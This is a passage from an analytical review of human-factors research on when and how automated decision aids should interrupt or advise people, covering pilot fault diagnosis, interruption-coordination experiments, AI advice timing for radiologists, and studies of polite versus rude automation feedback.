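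The theory alone does not explain the 2004 result, because both versions of the aid displayed text on the same screen. The explanation also depends on timing. People using the patient aid could read the gauges and messages at separate times, whereas those using the interruptive aid had to read both at once.

Speech would reduce the competition for the pilot's eyes, but Wickens notes that sounds often draw attention away from an ongoing task when they should not. The pilot also can't return to a spoken message after it ends, but can read text later. Wickens intended the scores for comparing designs, and they cannot show how many diagnoses a pilot would get wrong.

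### Why redundant messages still cost something

A pilot has to read a message to find out that it is redundant. They have to look away from the gauge, read the message, work out which reading it refers to, compare that with what they are doing, and conclude that they don't need to do anything. Useful advice takes the same effort, but it helps with the diagnosis. Grice expected people to look for a point in surplus information, and a pilot who does so may also open another display to make sure nothing has changed.

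This fits Parasuraman and Miller's account, in which specific instructions did harm and general reminders did not. People don't have to compare a familiar reminder to keep an eye on the engines with their current step. Hodgetts and Jones also found that complex interruptions delay people more than simple ones, which is consistent with this account.

One result from the UNRAVEL experiments, however, is evidence against the idea that an interruption is worse when its material relates to the main task. Of the students who typed four characters, half typed letters that were also answers in the main task, and half typed digits. The number of errors did not differ significantly between the groups. But random letters do not tell anyone what to do, so this is only weak evidence about instructions.

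Redundancy could also lead to wrong answers by making people overconfident. If two faults are equally likely and an aid names the right one 60% of the time, a pilot should be 60% sure after one message, which means odds of 1.5 to 1. A second message based on the same sensor reading adds no new evidence. A pilot who treats it as independent confirmation will multiply the odds by 1.5 again, reach 2.25 to 1, and feel 69% sure. That might be enough to stop them checking the temperature. Parasuraman and Miller did not measure confidence in their 2004 experiment, so applying this explanation to their results is speculative. If it is right, repetition should be most dangerous when the aid is wrong.

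### Hurrying the next query

The interruptive aid also prompted people to start the next query before they had finished the current one. A pilot may need to watch a pressure reading for several seconds to see whether it is falling steadily or jumping about, which might suggest a faulty sensor. Pilots who move on early when prompted have a worse answer to use in the rest of the diagnosis.

Small losses of this kind multiply. If a pilot who takes their time interprets each gauge correctly 90% of the time, they will interpret two in a row correctly 81% of the time. If hurrying lowers their accuracy to 75% per gauge, they will get both right only 56% of the time. Memory may add to the problem. Altmann and Trafton's model implies that people need a second or two to store a new goal firmly, and a pilot who gets the next instruction within that time may never store the current one.

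Hurry may also encourage people to settle on the first explanation that seems to fit. Parasuraman and Miller's sample message mentions a possible flame-out. A hurried pilot who finds the temperature a little low may accept that explanation and stop before noticing that the pressure reading was erratic. If so, errors should cluster on the first fault the aid mentions, and people should spend less time on each gauge. Parasuraman and Miller did not report the kinds of error or the time spent on each query, although one participant complained that the computer would not wait.

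Some evidence suggests that interruption alone does not have this effect. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports no sign that an interruption changed how people gathered information or made their choices worse overall. People seemed to remember part of what they had learned before the interruption and combine it with what they learned afterwards. But an interruption that only makes people pause is different from an instruction to move on, so pacing remains a plausible mechanism, though it lacks a direct test.

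### Trust and annoyance

The remaining explanation is that bad manners make people less willing to use a good aid. Parasuraman and Miller built on Lee and See, who had distinguished three routes to trust. On the analytic route, people judge a machine by its record and by what they know of how it works. On the analogical route, they trust it if it behaves like people they have found trustworthy, and on the affective route, they trust it if they like dealing with it. Parasuraman and Miller expected people to use the last two as shortcuts with complicated machines.

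An aid that interrupts loses trust through both shortcuts, because it behaves like an inconsiderate colleague and is irritating to work with. The pilot trusts it less than its record deserves, delays reading its advice or ignores it, and so misses the benefit of help that is usually right.

A distinctive prediction of this explanation is that interruptions should do more harm when the aid is more reliable, because the pilot then loses more by ignoring it. Suppose that pilots diagnose half the faults correctly when they ignore the aid, that they are right as often as the aid when they follow it, and that annoyance reduces the share of advice they follow from 90% to 60%. Correct diagnoses then fall from 77% to 68% with an 80% reliable aid, but only from 59% to 56% with a 60% reliable aid. Parasuraman and Miller reported that patient messages helped regardless of reliability, which doesn't support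 this prediction, but a study with sixteen people could easily have missed a difference of this size.

Trust ratings did drop with interruptive messages, as the annoyance explanation requires. But the wrong diagnoses may have lowered trust, because participants who had just made several may have blamed the aid. The evidence that trust affects use is even weaker. Among the Army aviators Ranes and colleagues tested, trust scores did not predict who used the automation. On present evidence, annoyance explains the lower ratings better than it explains the wrong diagnoses.

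### What the control group can separate

In Parasuraman and Miller's four-person control group, it made no significant difference whether a general reminder interrupted a diagnosis. The table shows how much harm to expect under each mechanism if the pilot is reading a gauge when such a reminder, or either kind of specific instruction from the main experiment, arrives.

| Mechanism | General reminder | Instruction the pilot is already following | Next instruction, too early |
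|---|---|---|---|
| Lost place | Harm, if the pilot attends to it | Little harm, and possibly some help | Harm |
| Competition for eyes and words | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Redundancy | Little harm | Harm | Little harm |
| Pacing | Little harm | Harm if the pilot feels hurried | Harm |
| Annoyance | Little harm | Harm | Harm |

The control group appears to count against competition for the eyes, because people have to read general reminders too. It favours redundancy, pacing and annoyance, as Parasuraman and Miller concluded, but it cannot separate the three, because a general reminder involves none of them. It also cannot rule out lost place. A pilot who recognizes a familiar reminder at a glance can keep the current goal in mind, whereas the students in the UNRAVEL task had to set theirs aside. With only four people, even the evidence against competition is weak.

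An experiment could separate more of these explanations by giving all three kinds of message at the same moment in a query. The most informative comparison would be between the two specific instructions. If redundancy is the main problem, the repeated instruction should disrupt diagnosis more, and if people are losing their place, the early one should. Annoyance would be harder to isolate because both instructions are irritating, so researchers would also have to record how often people followed the advice.

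### Deciding whether to speak now or wait

A designer does not have to know the mechanism to see that an interruption has a cost, and can weigh that cost against the cost of waiting. The rule from Horvitz described earlier compares stepping in with doing nothing, given how likely it is that the user wants help. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out a rule for timing. In simplified form:

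net value of speaking now = (loss per second of delay × seconds until the person would look anyway) − expected cost of interrupting

The system should deliver the message now if the result is positive and wait for a less disruptive moment if it is negative. When the person is already doing what the message recommends, the number of seconds is zero and the result can't be positive, so the rule implies dropping redundant messages, as the patient aid does.

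Horvitz and colleagues designed this for email. Their software would estimate a message's urgency from its text, and guess what the user was doing from their calendar, office sounds, and mouse and keyboard use. The expected cost of interrupting is the average cost across the things the user might be doing, weighted by the probability of each. It includes both distraction and covering part of the screen, so a notice that sits over the user's work until they remove it has a higher cost than one that disappears by itself.

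The numbers in this example, which applies the rule to an engine monitor, are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Without advice, a pilot correctly diagnoses 50% of faults. Correct advice raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by 40 percentage points, and wrong advice lowers it by 10. An interruption lowers it by 15 points if the pilot is in the middle of a query, which is true 70% of the time, and by 5 points otherwise. The expected reduction from an interruption is therefore 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5, or 12 points. A patient aid avoids this reduction but has to wait ten seconds on average.

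The patient aid's delay does no harm when the fault is slow. The interruptive aid that is 80% reliable gives 50 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 10 − 12 = 68 correct diagnoses in 100. The patient aid that is 60% reliable gives 50 + 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 10 = 70. The less reliable aid does better because the other aid's extra reliability adds only 10 correct diagnoses, while its interruptions remove 12.

Now suppose the fault develops quickly, and every second of delay lowers the chance of a correct diagnosis by 2 points. Waiting lowers that chance by 20 points and interrupting still lowers it by 12, so the aid should interrupt, which leaves the chance 8 points higher than waiting would.

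| Aid | Correct diagnoses in 100, slow fault | Correct diagnoses in 100, fast fault |
|---|---|---|
| 80% reliable, interruptive | 68 | 68 |
| 80% reliable, patient | 80 | 60 |
| 60% reliable, interruptive | 58 | 58 |
| 60% reliable, patient | 70 | 50 |

With these numbers, interrupting is the better policy when the penalty for delay exceeds 1.2 points per second. An aid that can detect what the pilot is doing could choose when to interrupt. If the penalty is 1 point per second, the aid should give its message immediately to a pilot who is between queries, because interrupting then loses 5 points and waiting loses 10. If the pilot is in the middle of a query, the aid should wait, because interrupting would lose 15 points.

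Horvitz observed that the more deeply a user is focused on another task, the more certain a system should be before it interrupts, but that the more rushed the user is, the less certain it needs to be, because failing to help then does more harm. A pilot in an emergency is likely to be both absorbed and rushed. The first is a reason to wait and the second a reason to interrupt, so knowing how busy the pilot is isn't enough to decide between them.

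A short warning may be better than either interrupting at once or waiting the full ten seconds. For the fast fault, the delay from a two-second warning would lower accuracy with the 80% reliable aid by only 4 points. If the warning prevented all the harm from interruption, the pilot would get 76 diagnoses in 100 right, more than with either alternative. Preventing even half of that harm would make the warning worthwhile. It is unclear whether it would do so for an experienced crew, because the benefit of the eight-second warning in the 2003 experiment was no longer detectable after the first 20-minute session.

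## Experiments on the timing of interruptions and advice

Laboratory experiments have measured how much interruptions and waiting for advice harm performance. Researchers give people the same interruptions or advice at different moments and compare how well they do. These experiments used other tasks, and nobody has measured either effect in pilots with a failing engine.

### Four ways to deliver an interruption

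McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, compared four methods that a computer can use when it has something for a busy person to deal with:

- With immediate interruption, the computer interrupts at once, whatever the person is doing.
- With negotiated interruption, it announces that something is waiting, and the person decides when to turn to it, or whether to.
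- With mediated interruption, a separate program chooses the moment, for example by estimating how busy the person is.
- With scheduled interruption, the computer saves everything up for fixed times that the person knows in advance.

The 36 participants, most of them engineering students, played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. Players had to bounce each jumper in three places over 13.7 seconds to save them. Each trial lasted four and a half minutes, during which 59 jumpers and 80 matching problems appeared. For each problem, the player saw a coloured shape and had to pick another of the same colour or the same form. The problem covered the game, which kept running, so jumpers could fall while the player could not see them.

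After about an hour of practice, each player did two trials with each method, two with the game alone, and two with the problems alone. The immediate method showed each problem as soon as it arose. The negotiated method flashed a blank problem for 0.15 seconds, and players used two keys to bring up the waiting problems or put them away. The mediated method counted the jumpers on the screen and, while there were many, held problems back until the queue grew too long. The scheduled method switched to the waiting problems every 25 seconds. Only the negotiated method let players return to the game before clearing the queue.

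| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpers saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Key presses per jumper saved | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |
| Wrong answers to matching problems | All except immediate | Immediate |
| Matching problems left undone | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Time from a problem's arrival to its answer | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
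| Time to answer once the problem was on the screen | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |
| Keying mistakes | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |

No method was best on every measure, because a player who leaves a problem until the game is calm saves more jumpers but answers it later. Negotiation let players postpone problems, and they saved the most jumpers but left more problems undone. With the immediate method, players answered soonest but gave the most wrong answers, partly because they attempted more problems. The percentage of attempted problems that players got wrong differed significantly only between the immediate and scheduled methods.

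The effects could be large. For example, out of 118 jumpers in two trials, one player saved 80 with no interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 with either immediate or mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones.

Knowing the schedule did not make up for being away from the game so long. Problems arrived every 3.4 seconds on average, so about seven were waiting at each switch. If a player spent one second on each, the game would be out of sight for seven seconds, which is half the time a jumper needed for three bounces.

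More surprisingly, players did not save significantly more jumpers with the mediated method than with the immediate one, even though the mediated method comes closest to the considerate automation that designers have in mind. The program may have had few good moments to choose from. A jumper whom the player saved stayed on the screen for 16.9 seconds, so a perfect player would have seen 3.7 jumpers at a time on average. Missed jumpers disappeared sooner, but the screen must still have been crowded much of the time. When three jumpers were visible, the program interrupted as soon as more than four problems were waiting, so the length of the queue probably often triggered the interruption. The program also counted jumpers without checking whether one was about to land, which players could see.

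Seventeen players liked the negotiated method best, but five ranked it last. Players tended to do better at the game with the method they ranked first, whereas their ratings of individual methods were not substantially related to their performance. They ranked the methods after playing, so doing well with a method may have led them to prefer it. Even so, asking people to compare several designs seems to reveal more than asking how much they like one. This is another reason to be cautious about the trust ratings from 2004.

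The patient aid in Parasuraman and Miller's experiment combined parts of negotiation and mediation. As in negotiation, it announced a message in advance, but the participant could not delay the message beyond the five-second warning. As in mediation, the system chose when to interrupt, but it waited until it detected that a query had ended instead of estimating how busy the participant was. This may have avoided the problem McFarlane's mediator had. However, McFarlane's interruptions were unrelated to the game and could only distract from it, whereas an aid's advice can help with the task it interrupts.

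### Waiting for the end of a task

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, tested the simple rule of waiting until a person finishes the current task before interrupting, which a computer could follow without judging anyone's workload. Fifty people each did 18 tasks averaging about half a minute, such as adding four numbers, counting words in a table or filling in a form. Twelve times, a window covered their work and they had to choose a headline for a news item or decide what to do with some shares. The window appeared about halfway through a task for half the people and between tasks for the other half. Both groups did the same amount of work.

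Interruptions in the middle of a task slowed people down, even excluding the time spent on the interruption. Counting took 27% longer than when the same people worked undisturbed (19.3 seconds instead of 15.3), adding took 24% longer, and filling in a form took 3% longer. Interruptions between tasks had no significant effect on speed. The people interrupted mid-task also made twice as many errors (0.22 per task compared with 0.11). They rated the interruptions as more annoying (11.4 compared with 7.3 on a scale from 1 to 25), and their anxiety scores rose about twice as much over the session.

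Oddly, people in the mid-task group made about as many errors on uninterrupted tasks as on the ones the window had covered. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expect an interruption hold some attention in reserve for it, although they did not test this. If they are right, an interruptive aid could make a pilot misdiagnose even the faults for which its advice was well timed.

Holding a message from the middle of a half-minute task until the end delays it by about 15 seconds, which is too long for the fast-developing fault in the earlier example. Even between tasks, people found an interruption more annoying after a hard task than after an easy one, and one said that the harder the task, the more they wanted a break first. The patient aid could suggest the next query as soon as the participant had finished the last one, so a short pause might have improved it.

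### Holding messages back from overloaded people

A system that measures workload directly might find better moments than McFarlane's program did. In *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012) describe one they built for soldiers on foot, called the Communications Scheduler. It estimated the wearer's workload from brain and heart sensors. In earlier tests with people on the move, these estimates were right 70% to 95% of the time. When workload was high, the system turned low-priority radio messages into text on a handheld device and played a louder tone before high-priority ones. It kept diverting low-priority messages until workload had fallen and the wearer had pressed a button to confirm that they had caught up with the texts.

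Eight men without military experience took part in an outdoor experiment. Each played a platoon leader who walked a route while keeping a running count of the civilians and soldiers reported over the radio. The radio carried 8.7 messages a minute in the busy trials and 3.8 in the quiet ones. He also had to order a squad forward once all three squads were in position, solve arithmetic problems that came up twice a minute, and, in the busy trials, keep track of the overall mission.

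In the busy trials, the scheduler significantly improved both the counts (p = 0.02) and the squad orders (p = 0.01). The men responded to the arithmetic alerts in 3.8 seconds instead of 8.6, but this difference was not statistically significant. In the quiet trials, the scheduler made no significant difference to any of these tasks.

The scheduler brought this improvement but harmed the mission as a whole. At the end of each busy trial, the men answered three questions about the low-priority messages. They got 30% right without the scheduler and none right with it, because they had left the texts unread. Dorneich and colleagues report this drop as significant (p = 0.04), but they had data from only five of the men and used an approximate test. An exact version of that test cannot give a p value below 0.06 with five people, even if all five do worse. The drop is still hard to dismiss, because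 the score fell to zero and the unread texts explain why.

A system that holds a message for a busy person may therefore never deliver it in time to be useful. McFarlane's players had the same difficulty with negotiated interruptions, which they often put off until it was too late. The 2004 patient aid avoided this problem by displaying its advice as soon as the query ended, so participants did not have to remember to fetch it. Dorneich and colleagues also gave the men no quiet period before the questions, and some might have caught up if given one.

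The scheduler changed the timing of the messages and also replaced speech with text. Someone who is walking and counting can hear a radio, but has to stop and look at a handheld screen. The form of information can determine whether it helps. Cabitza (2023) describes a study in which Tschandl and colleagues gave 302 clinicians AI support in three formats for judging skin abnormalities. The support improved their accuracy only when it showed a confidence score for every relevant diagnosis. Some of the lost awareness in the scheduler experiment may therefore come from the switch to text, and replaying the spoken messages later might have reduced that loss.

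### Interrupting doctors in the middle of a case

None of the experiments above involved diagnosis. In *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) gave 20 written cases to 152 residents, who are doctors in specialist training, and 46 emergency physicians. Visual and auditory interruptions during some of the cases added about 8 seconds to the time a case took and had no effect on accuracy. Experience had a large effect, with physicians diagnosing 71% of cases correctly and residents 43%.

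Such a comparison could miss the kind of harm that Bailey and Konstan found. Each doctor diagnosed both interrupted and uninterrupted cases, so if expecting to be interrupted had made the doctors worse at everything, their performance would have dropped equally on both.

In *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by including a separate group of residents who were not interrupted. They expected interruptions to lower accuracy. When the first experiment showed no such effect, they changed the design twice to make one more likely to appear.

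| Experiment | Residents | Interruption | Accuracy, interrupted | Accuracy, uninterrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | Word puzzle or anagram after 15 seconds' reading, in every other case | 0.88 out of 2 | 0.91 out of 2 |
| 2 | 78 | Medical request about something else, between the patient's history and the test results | 0.95 out of 2 | 0.94 out of 2 |
| 3 | 30 | As in experiment 2, with time pressure | 0.42 out of 1 | 0.37 out of 1 |

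In the first experiment, the residents saw the whole case again after the interruption, so they did not need to remember it. In the second, they could not go back to the history. In a typical interruption, they learned that an intern had new information about another patient and were asked for their opinion. In the third, a display showed everyone as behind schedule after each case, whatever their actual speed.

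None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The 95% confidence interval for the second experiment, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from a loss of about 7 percentage points of the maximum score to a gain of about 8. This rules out a large effect but not a smaller one that would still matter in a hospital. The interrupted residents in that experiment took 699 seconds per case, compared with 505 for those who were not interrupted, but Alajaji and colleagues do not make clear whether this includes the time spent answering the interruption.

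Alajaji and colleagues suggest that residents may form a preliminary diagnosis from the history, so the later findings only have to support it. A doctor who already suspects an overactive thyroid has one idea to remember during the interruption, whereas a pilot partway through a sequence of queries has to remember several readings and what to check next. The doctors could also take an extra eight seconds to recover because nothing else needed their attention, but a pilot who is hand-flying an aircraft may not have that time.

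Interruptions seem to cause errors when trained people carry out a procedure under time constraints. *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design* (McFarlane and Latorella, 2002) describes an earlier study by Latorella, who put airline pilots in a simulator resembling a Boeing 747. When abrupt instructions from air traffic control interrupted a procedure during descent and approach, the pilots were about 53% more likely to make an error in the procedure, and they failed to tune the radio to the control tower about 14% more often. Such a procedure is more like the UNRAVEL task than a written case, because the pilot has to remember which step comes next.

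McFarlane and Latorella review research by Speier, Valacich and Vessey, who found that interruptions improved decisions on simple tasks and worsened them on complex ones. People doing simple tasks had apparently let their minds wander, and the interruptions made them concentrate.

Experiments on doctors have given mixed results on whether hurrying people harms diagnosis. When Monteiro and colleagues told some doctors to work fast, they took 55 seconds per case instead of 73 and were just as accurate. But Alajaji and colleagues cite earlier work by their own group in which time pressure reduced accuracy, apparently because residents felt stressed and considered fewer possible diagnoses. In both lines of research, the doctors still decided when to leave each piece of evidence, so neither tests the interruptive aid's premature prompts.

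Written cases do not require the visual search that a radiologist has to do. After an interruption, someone reading a written case can resume from the last line they remember, but a radiologist has no comparable marker for which areas of an X-ray they have already examined. The results for residents therefore do not show that interruptions in a reading room are harmless.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

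An AI system that reads medical images can show its findings with the image or wait until the radiologist has recorded a judgement. Early advice can direct attention to something the radiologist would have missed, but it can also cause anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and marked those scoring 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw these results with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional judgement first, then clicked a button to reveal the results and could change their answers.

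Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start agreed with them on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who judged first. The gap looks small because most findings were absent and easy to agree on. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. Crossing the 60% threshold for the red triangle raised the probability that a radiologist would report a finding by 24 percentage points in the first group and 11 in the second, although a score of 61% is hardly better evidence than 59%. This anchoring was minimal for findings that needed urgent treatment, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over them.

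Accuracy was nearly the same with early advice (91%) and late advice (90%). The AI alone scored 94%, but this is a poor measure of its flags, because only 7% of findings were present and a program that never flagged anything would have scored 93%. Only 52% of the AI's flags were correct.

Fogliato and colleagues also did what Parasuraman and Miller had not done and separated the cases in which the advice was right from those in which it was wrong. For the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree, the radiologists' accuracy was as follows:

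| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Early advice raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, early advice improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, so an 80% reliable aid should give its answer early and a 60% reliable one should wait. The study was too small to establish where this threshold lies, since the 4-point difference is smaller than its standard error. It still illustrates why the best timing may depend on reliability, whereas Parasuraman and Miller reported that patient messages helped at both levels of reliability.

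Radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. Their results were therefore close to what they would have achieved without AI, and the group that received advice early did about one percentage point better. The radiologists who judged first also rated the AI as less useful than the other group did. Judging first did not take significantly longer, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image, but reading speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference.

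Fogliato and colleagues offer several reasons why people seldom revise a judgement. They may not want to waste the effort they have put in, they tend to look for evidence that they were right, and reopening a finished analysis takes effort, just as returning to an interrupted task does. *The Devil's Advocate*, which reports an experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (doctors who specialize in rehabilitation), adds professional pride. It argues that late advice encourages doctors to compare it with their existing conclusions, so any contradiction stands out and can feel like a threat, particularly to senior experts whose standing depends on making their own decisions.

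Earlier experiments with non-experts gave mixed results. According to the review by Fogliato and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less often if they had to decide before seeing it, Green and Chen found only a marginal gain in performance, and an earlier study by Fogliato's group found no difference. Other researchers delayed the advice without asking for an answer first, by showing it only on request or by making the program seem slow to load. These methods improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI, but people took longer to decide.

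According to *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, little research has examined when to show AI advice to doctors. Its experiment compares advice shown with the clinical information, advice shown after a first diagnosis, and a control condition, while physicians think aloud. Their remarks could reveal whether early advice changes which evidence they look for. Fogliato's study could not show this because the radiologists recorded only their answers. The form of the advice may also matter. The veterinary AI displayed a score and a triangle, but a current AI assistant can give reasons for an objection, which might make a radiologist less likely to ignore it.

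### Comparison with the 2004 results

Parasuraman and Miller based their claim that neutral interruptions do not harm diagnosis on tests of four people. Monteiro, Alajaji and their colleagues tested nearly 350 doctors and found the same result, which is much stronger support, but those doctors had only one task. McFarlane's players had a second task that they could not pause, and every method of interruption made them worse at it. If an interruptive aid harms a pilot's performance, some of that harm should appear in the steering and fuel scores, which Parasuraman and Miller's 2004 article leaves out.

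Participants in 2004 gave higher trust ratings to the aid that waited, while the radiologists found the AI less useful when it waited. These results seem to conflict, but the two systems waited for different events. The patient aid waited for the end of a query and then suggested where to look next, while the diagnosis was still open. The radiology system waited until the reader had reached an answer, so it could only confirm or contradict that answer. Advice about a diagnosis is poorly timed at the end of that diagnosis, even though a boundary between tasks is a good moment for an unrelated message. A pilot who has already diagnosed a flame-out would probably also find a late suggestion to check the temperature less useful.

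The radiology study also offers some indirect evidence on redundant messages, which Parasuraman and Miller blamed for most of the harm. For the radiologists who judged first, more than four-fifths of the AI's results repeated what they had already concluded. The repetition did no measurable harm, since these radiologists changed almost none of their answers and took no longer over the images. But they had finished their own reading and chosen to open the results. None of these experiments tested the effect of telling people to do what they were already doing.

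## Experiments on polite and rude wording

The timing of a machine's message and the politeness of its wording can vary independently. Parasuraman and Miller varied only the timing. Most of the experiments that researchers cite as follow-ups instead varied the wording or tone of voice, and delivered the message at the same point in the task for everyone. They test a different claim, that people work better with a machine whose messages are polite.

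Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, described the 2004 experiment as a test of how politely an aid advised its user, though they explained that the polite version was patient and did not interrupt. Their own experiment varied the picture shown with the advice, not the timing or wording. Ninety people without diabetes answered questions about managing the disease, some with help from a simulated phone app that was right two-thirds of the time. The app showed its advice with a picture of either gears or a smiling doctor. The doctor raised trust mainly among younger adults, but both younger and older adults depended more on the app when they saw her.

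### A rude voice in a fire-fighting simulation

Parasuraman worked with De Visser, Shaw and colleagues on an early test of tone, *Could you be a little nicer?* (2009). They asked 14 people to monitor unmanned vehicles in a simulated fire and send them to rescue locations on request. With each request, an automated assistant recommended what to do in either a friendly or a rude tone of voice, and its advice was 60% or 80% reliable. Participants could expect a recommendation every time, so advice from the rude assistant was no more of a surprise than advice from the friendly one.

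Participants were more accurate with the rude voice. The researchers also asked questions during the task to measure situation awareness, or how well participants knew what was going on around them. Situation awareness was lower with the friendly, 60% reliable assistant than in the other three conditions.

A friendly voice may have led people to relax and check less. However, their awareness did not drop with the friendly assistant that was right 80% of the time, which gave them even more reason to relax. A harsh voice may also be easier to notice. De Visser and colleagues called their results preliminary. Their sample was even smaller than the one in 2004, so the experiment could detect only large effects.

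### Praise and blame after each decision

Guyton's thesis describes a much larger experiment, in which 208 Clemson students took part on their own computers at home. Guyton analysed data from 204 of them. About half played taxi dispatchers. They saw a map with six taxis, six customers and three buses they were meant to ignore, and had ten seconds to pick the taxi and customer that were closest together. The others played military commanders and matched friendly units with enemy units. The two tasks worked in the same way, so Guyton could test whether the apparent stakes mattered.

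An aid beside the map listed possible pairs and their distances. It either listed the pairs in random order or put the best pair first, and its calculations were right 60% or 80% of the time. Every student did 50 trials with each of the four combinations.

Only the message that appeared after each answer was polite or rude. Polite messages praised a correct match and encouraged the student to keep it up. After a mistake, they apologized and predicted success next time. Rude messages confirmed a correct match with the words "correct answer". After a mistake, they told the student they were wrong and, for example, that they had cost the company the fare.

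Guyton expected students to do better with polite feedback, but the results went the other way:

| Measure | Polite feedback | Rude feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches, taxi task | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Correct matches, battlefield task | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Correct matches with the best pair listed first, both tasks | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Students' rating of how much they relied on that list (10 to 100) | 53.0 | 59.8 |
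| Confidence that they could manage without the aid (10 to 100) | 66.7 | 62.8 |
| Workload (sum of six ratings) | 352 | 369 |

Guyton found all of these differences statistically significant except the one in the battlefield task. The 4.6-point gain in the taxi task was nearly twice the 2.4-point gain that students made across both tasks when the aid's reliability rose from 60% to 80%. Higher reliability produced the smaller gain partly because students could see the map and did not have to depend on the aid.

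Rude feedback raised workload only in the battlefield task, where it did not improve accuracy. The size of the increase is unclear because Guyton reports the workload for rude feedback in that task as 376 in one place and 362 in another. The workload for polite feedback was 338.

Total trust scores did not differ. Guyton treats the confidence ratings as partial evidence that polite feedback raises trust in automation, but the question was about the students' trust in themselves, and people who feel able to do without an aid do not necessarily trust it more. Guyton, Richard Pak and Ericka Rovira interpret the ratings as self-confidence in the later version of the study, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance*, which appeared in December 2024. They report that rude feedback lowered self-confidence and increased both reliance on the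 aid and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer in place of one's own judgement. According to the abstract, this improved performance with the most capable aid, which listed the best pair first and was 80% reliable.

### Why blame might help

The reliance explanation fits the numbers fairly well. Students who had the unsorted list got 60% of matches right. They would gain nothing by copying the top entry of a list that is right 60% of the time, but could gain up to 20 percentage points by copying one that is right 80% of the time. If rude feedback makes people doubt themselves and follow the aid, it should help most with the better aid. However, their own judgement would not improve, and if the aid were less accurate than its user, the same feedback would lead to more wrong matches.

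In the thesis, Guyton puts more weight on arousal. Under the Yerkes–Dodson law (1908), performance improves with pressure up to a point, then gets worse. Blame may have kept students alert or given them an opponent to beat. Students who received rude feedback did rate their task as more important, at 14.9 out of 21 compared with 13.1. That gap was twice the one between the ratings for commanding troops (14.8) and dispatching taxis (13.9).

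But if a sense of importance improves performance, students who received polite feedback should have done clearly better as commanders than as dispatchers. Their scores were only 1.3 points apart. Guyton did not measure arousal directly. The law is also hard to test this way because it predicts improvement at one level of pressure and decline at another, so it can fit almost any result after the fact.

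Guyton also suggests that the rude messages were shorter and more direct. When students in the rude group made a correct match, they saw "Correct answer", which takes less time to read than praise, a result and some encouragement. That message isn't rude, and these students got about two-thirds of their matches right, so about two-thirds of the messages they saw weren't rude. Blame appeared in red with an exclamation mark, while polite messages about mistakes had no colour. Marking errors clearly in red may help people whatever the wording.

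### Weaknesses of the evidence

The feedback in this experiment never interrupted a decision, because it appeared only after the student had answered. Guyton acknowledges that feedback after the answer is arguably a much weaker use of etiquette than commands given beforehand.

The experiment did include a concurrent task, in which a panel showed a new name every six seconds and students had to click a button whenever the name was Warren. Most of them ignored it, and the average score was 10%. Guyton dropped the 156 people who scored below 10% and analysed the remaining 48. Among the 25 who dispatched taxis, those who received rude feedback caught 48% of the Warrens and those who received polite feedback caught 36%. This comparison leaves out anyone who gave up on the second task because of the feedback, so it cannot show how wording affects people who have two things to do. The other three-quarters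 of the students were in effect doing a single task, so the experiment is a poor model of a pilot who has to keep steering while finding a fault.

The statistics also make the differences in accuracy look more certain than they are. Each of the 204 students supplied four scores, one per block, for a total of 816. Error degrees of freedom should be slightly below the number of independent observations, so a test comparing groups of students should have about 200. Guyton's tests have about 820, which suggests that the analysis treated each student's four scores as if they came from four different people.

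A rough correction shows how much this matters. The tests use a statistic called *F*, which compares the difference between groups with the spread within them. If *ρ* is the average correlation between one student's scores in different blocks, then:

corrected *F* ≈ *F* ÷ (1 + 3*ρ*)

For the taxi task, *F* was 7.42, and it has to exceed about 3.9 to be significant at the 5% level. The corrected value falls below that if *ρ* is more than about 0.3. The result for the list with the best pair first, which is based on two scores per student, loses significance at about the same correlation. Students who match taxis well in one block will probably do so in the next, so a correlation above 0.3 is quite likely. The overall difference in workload had an *F* of 13.2 and would remain significant up to a correlation of about 0.8.

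Guyton suggests that neutral or slightly rude messages could reduce overconfidence in people who are new to an automated system. That would be risky, because the evidence for extra workload is stronger than the evidence for improved accuracy. It would also make beginners more likely to accept an aid's answers before they had learned when to doubt them.

### Polite words and false answers

If rude feedback makes people depend more on an aid, polite wording might make them more sceptical. Pak and colleagues tested this in their chatbot study, which gave 196 students a difficult quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions. For each question, 120 of them clicked a button to get a chatbot's answer, which was false for 9 of the questions. The chatbot's wording was neutral for 68 of these students and included politeness markers such as "with respect" for the other 52.

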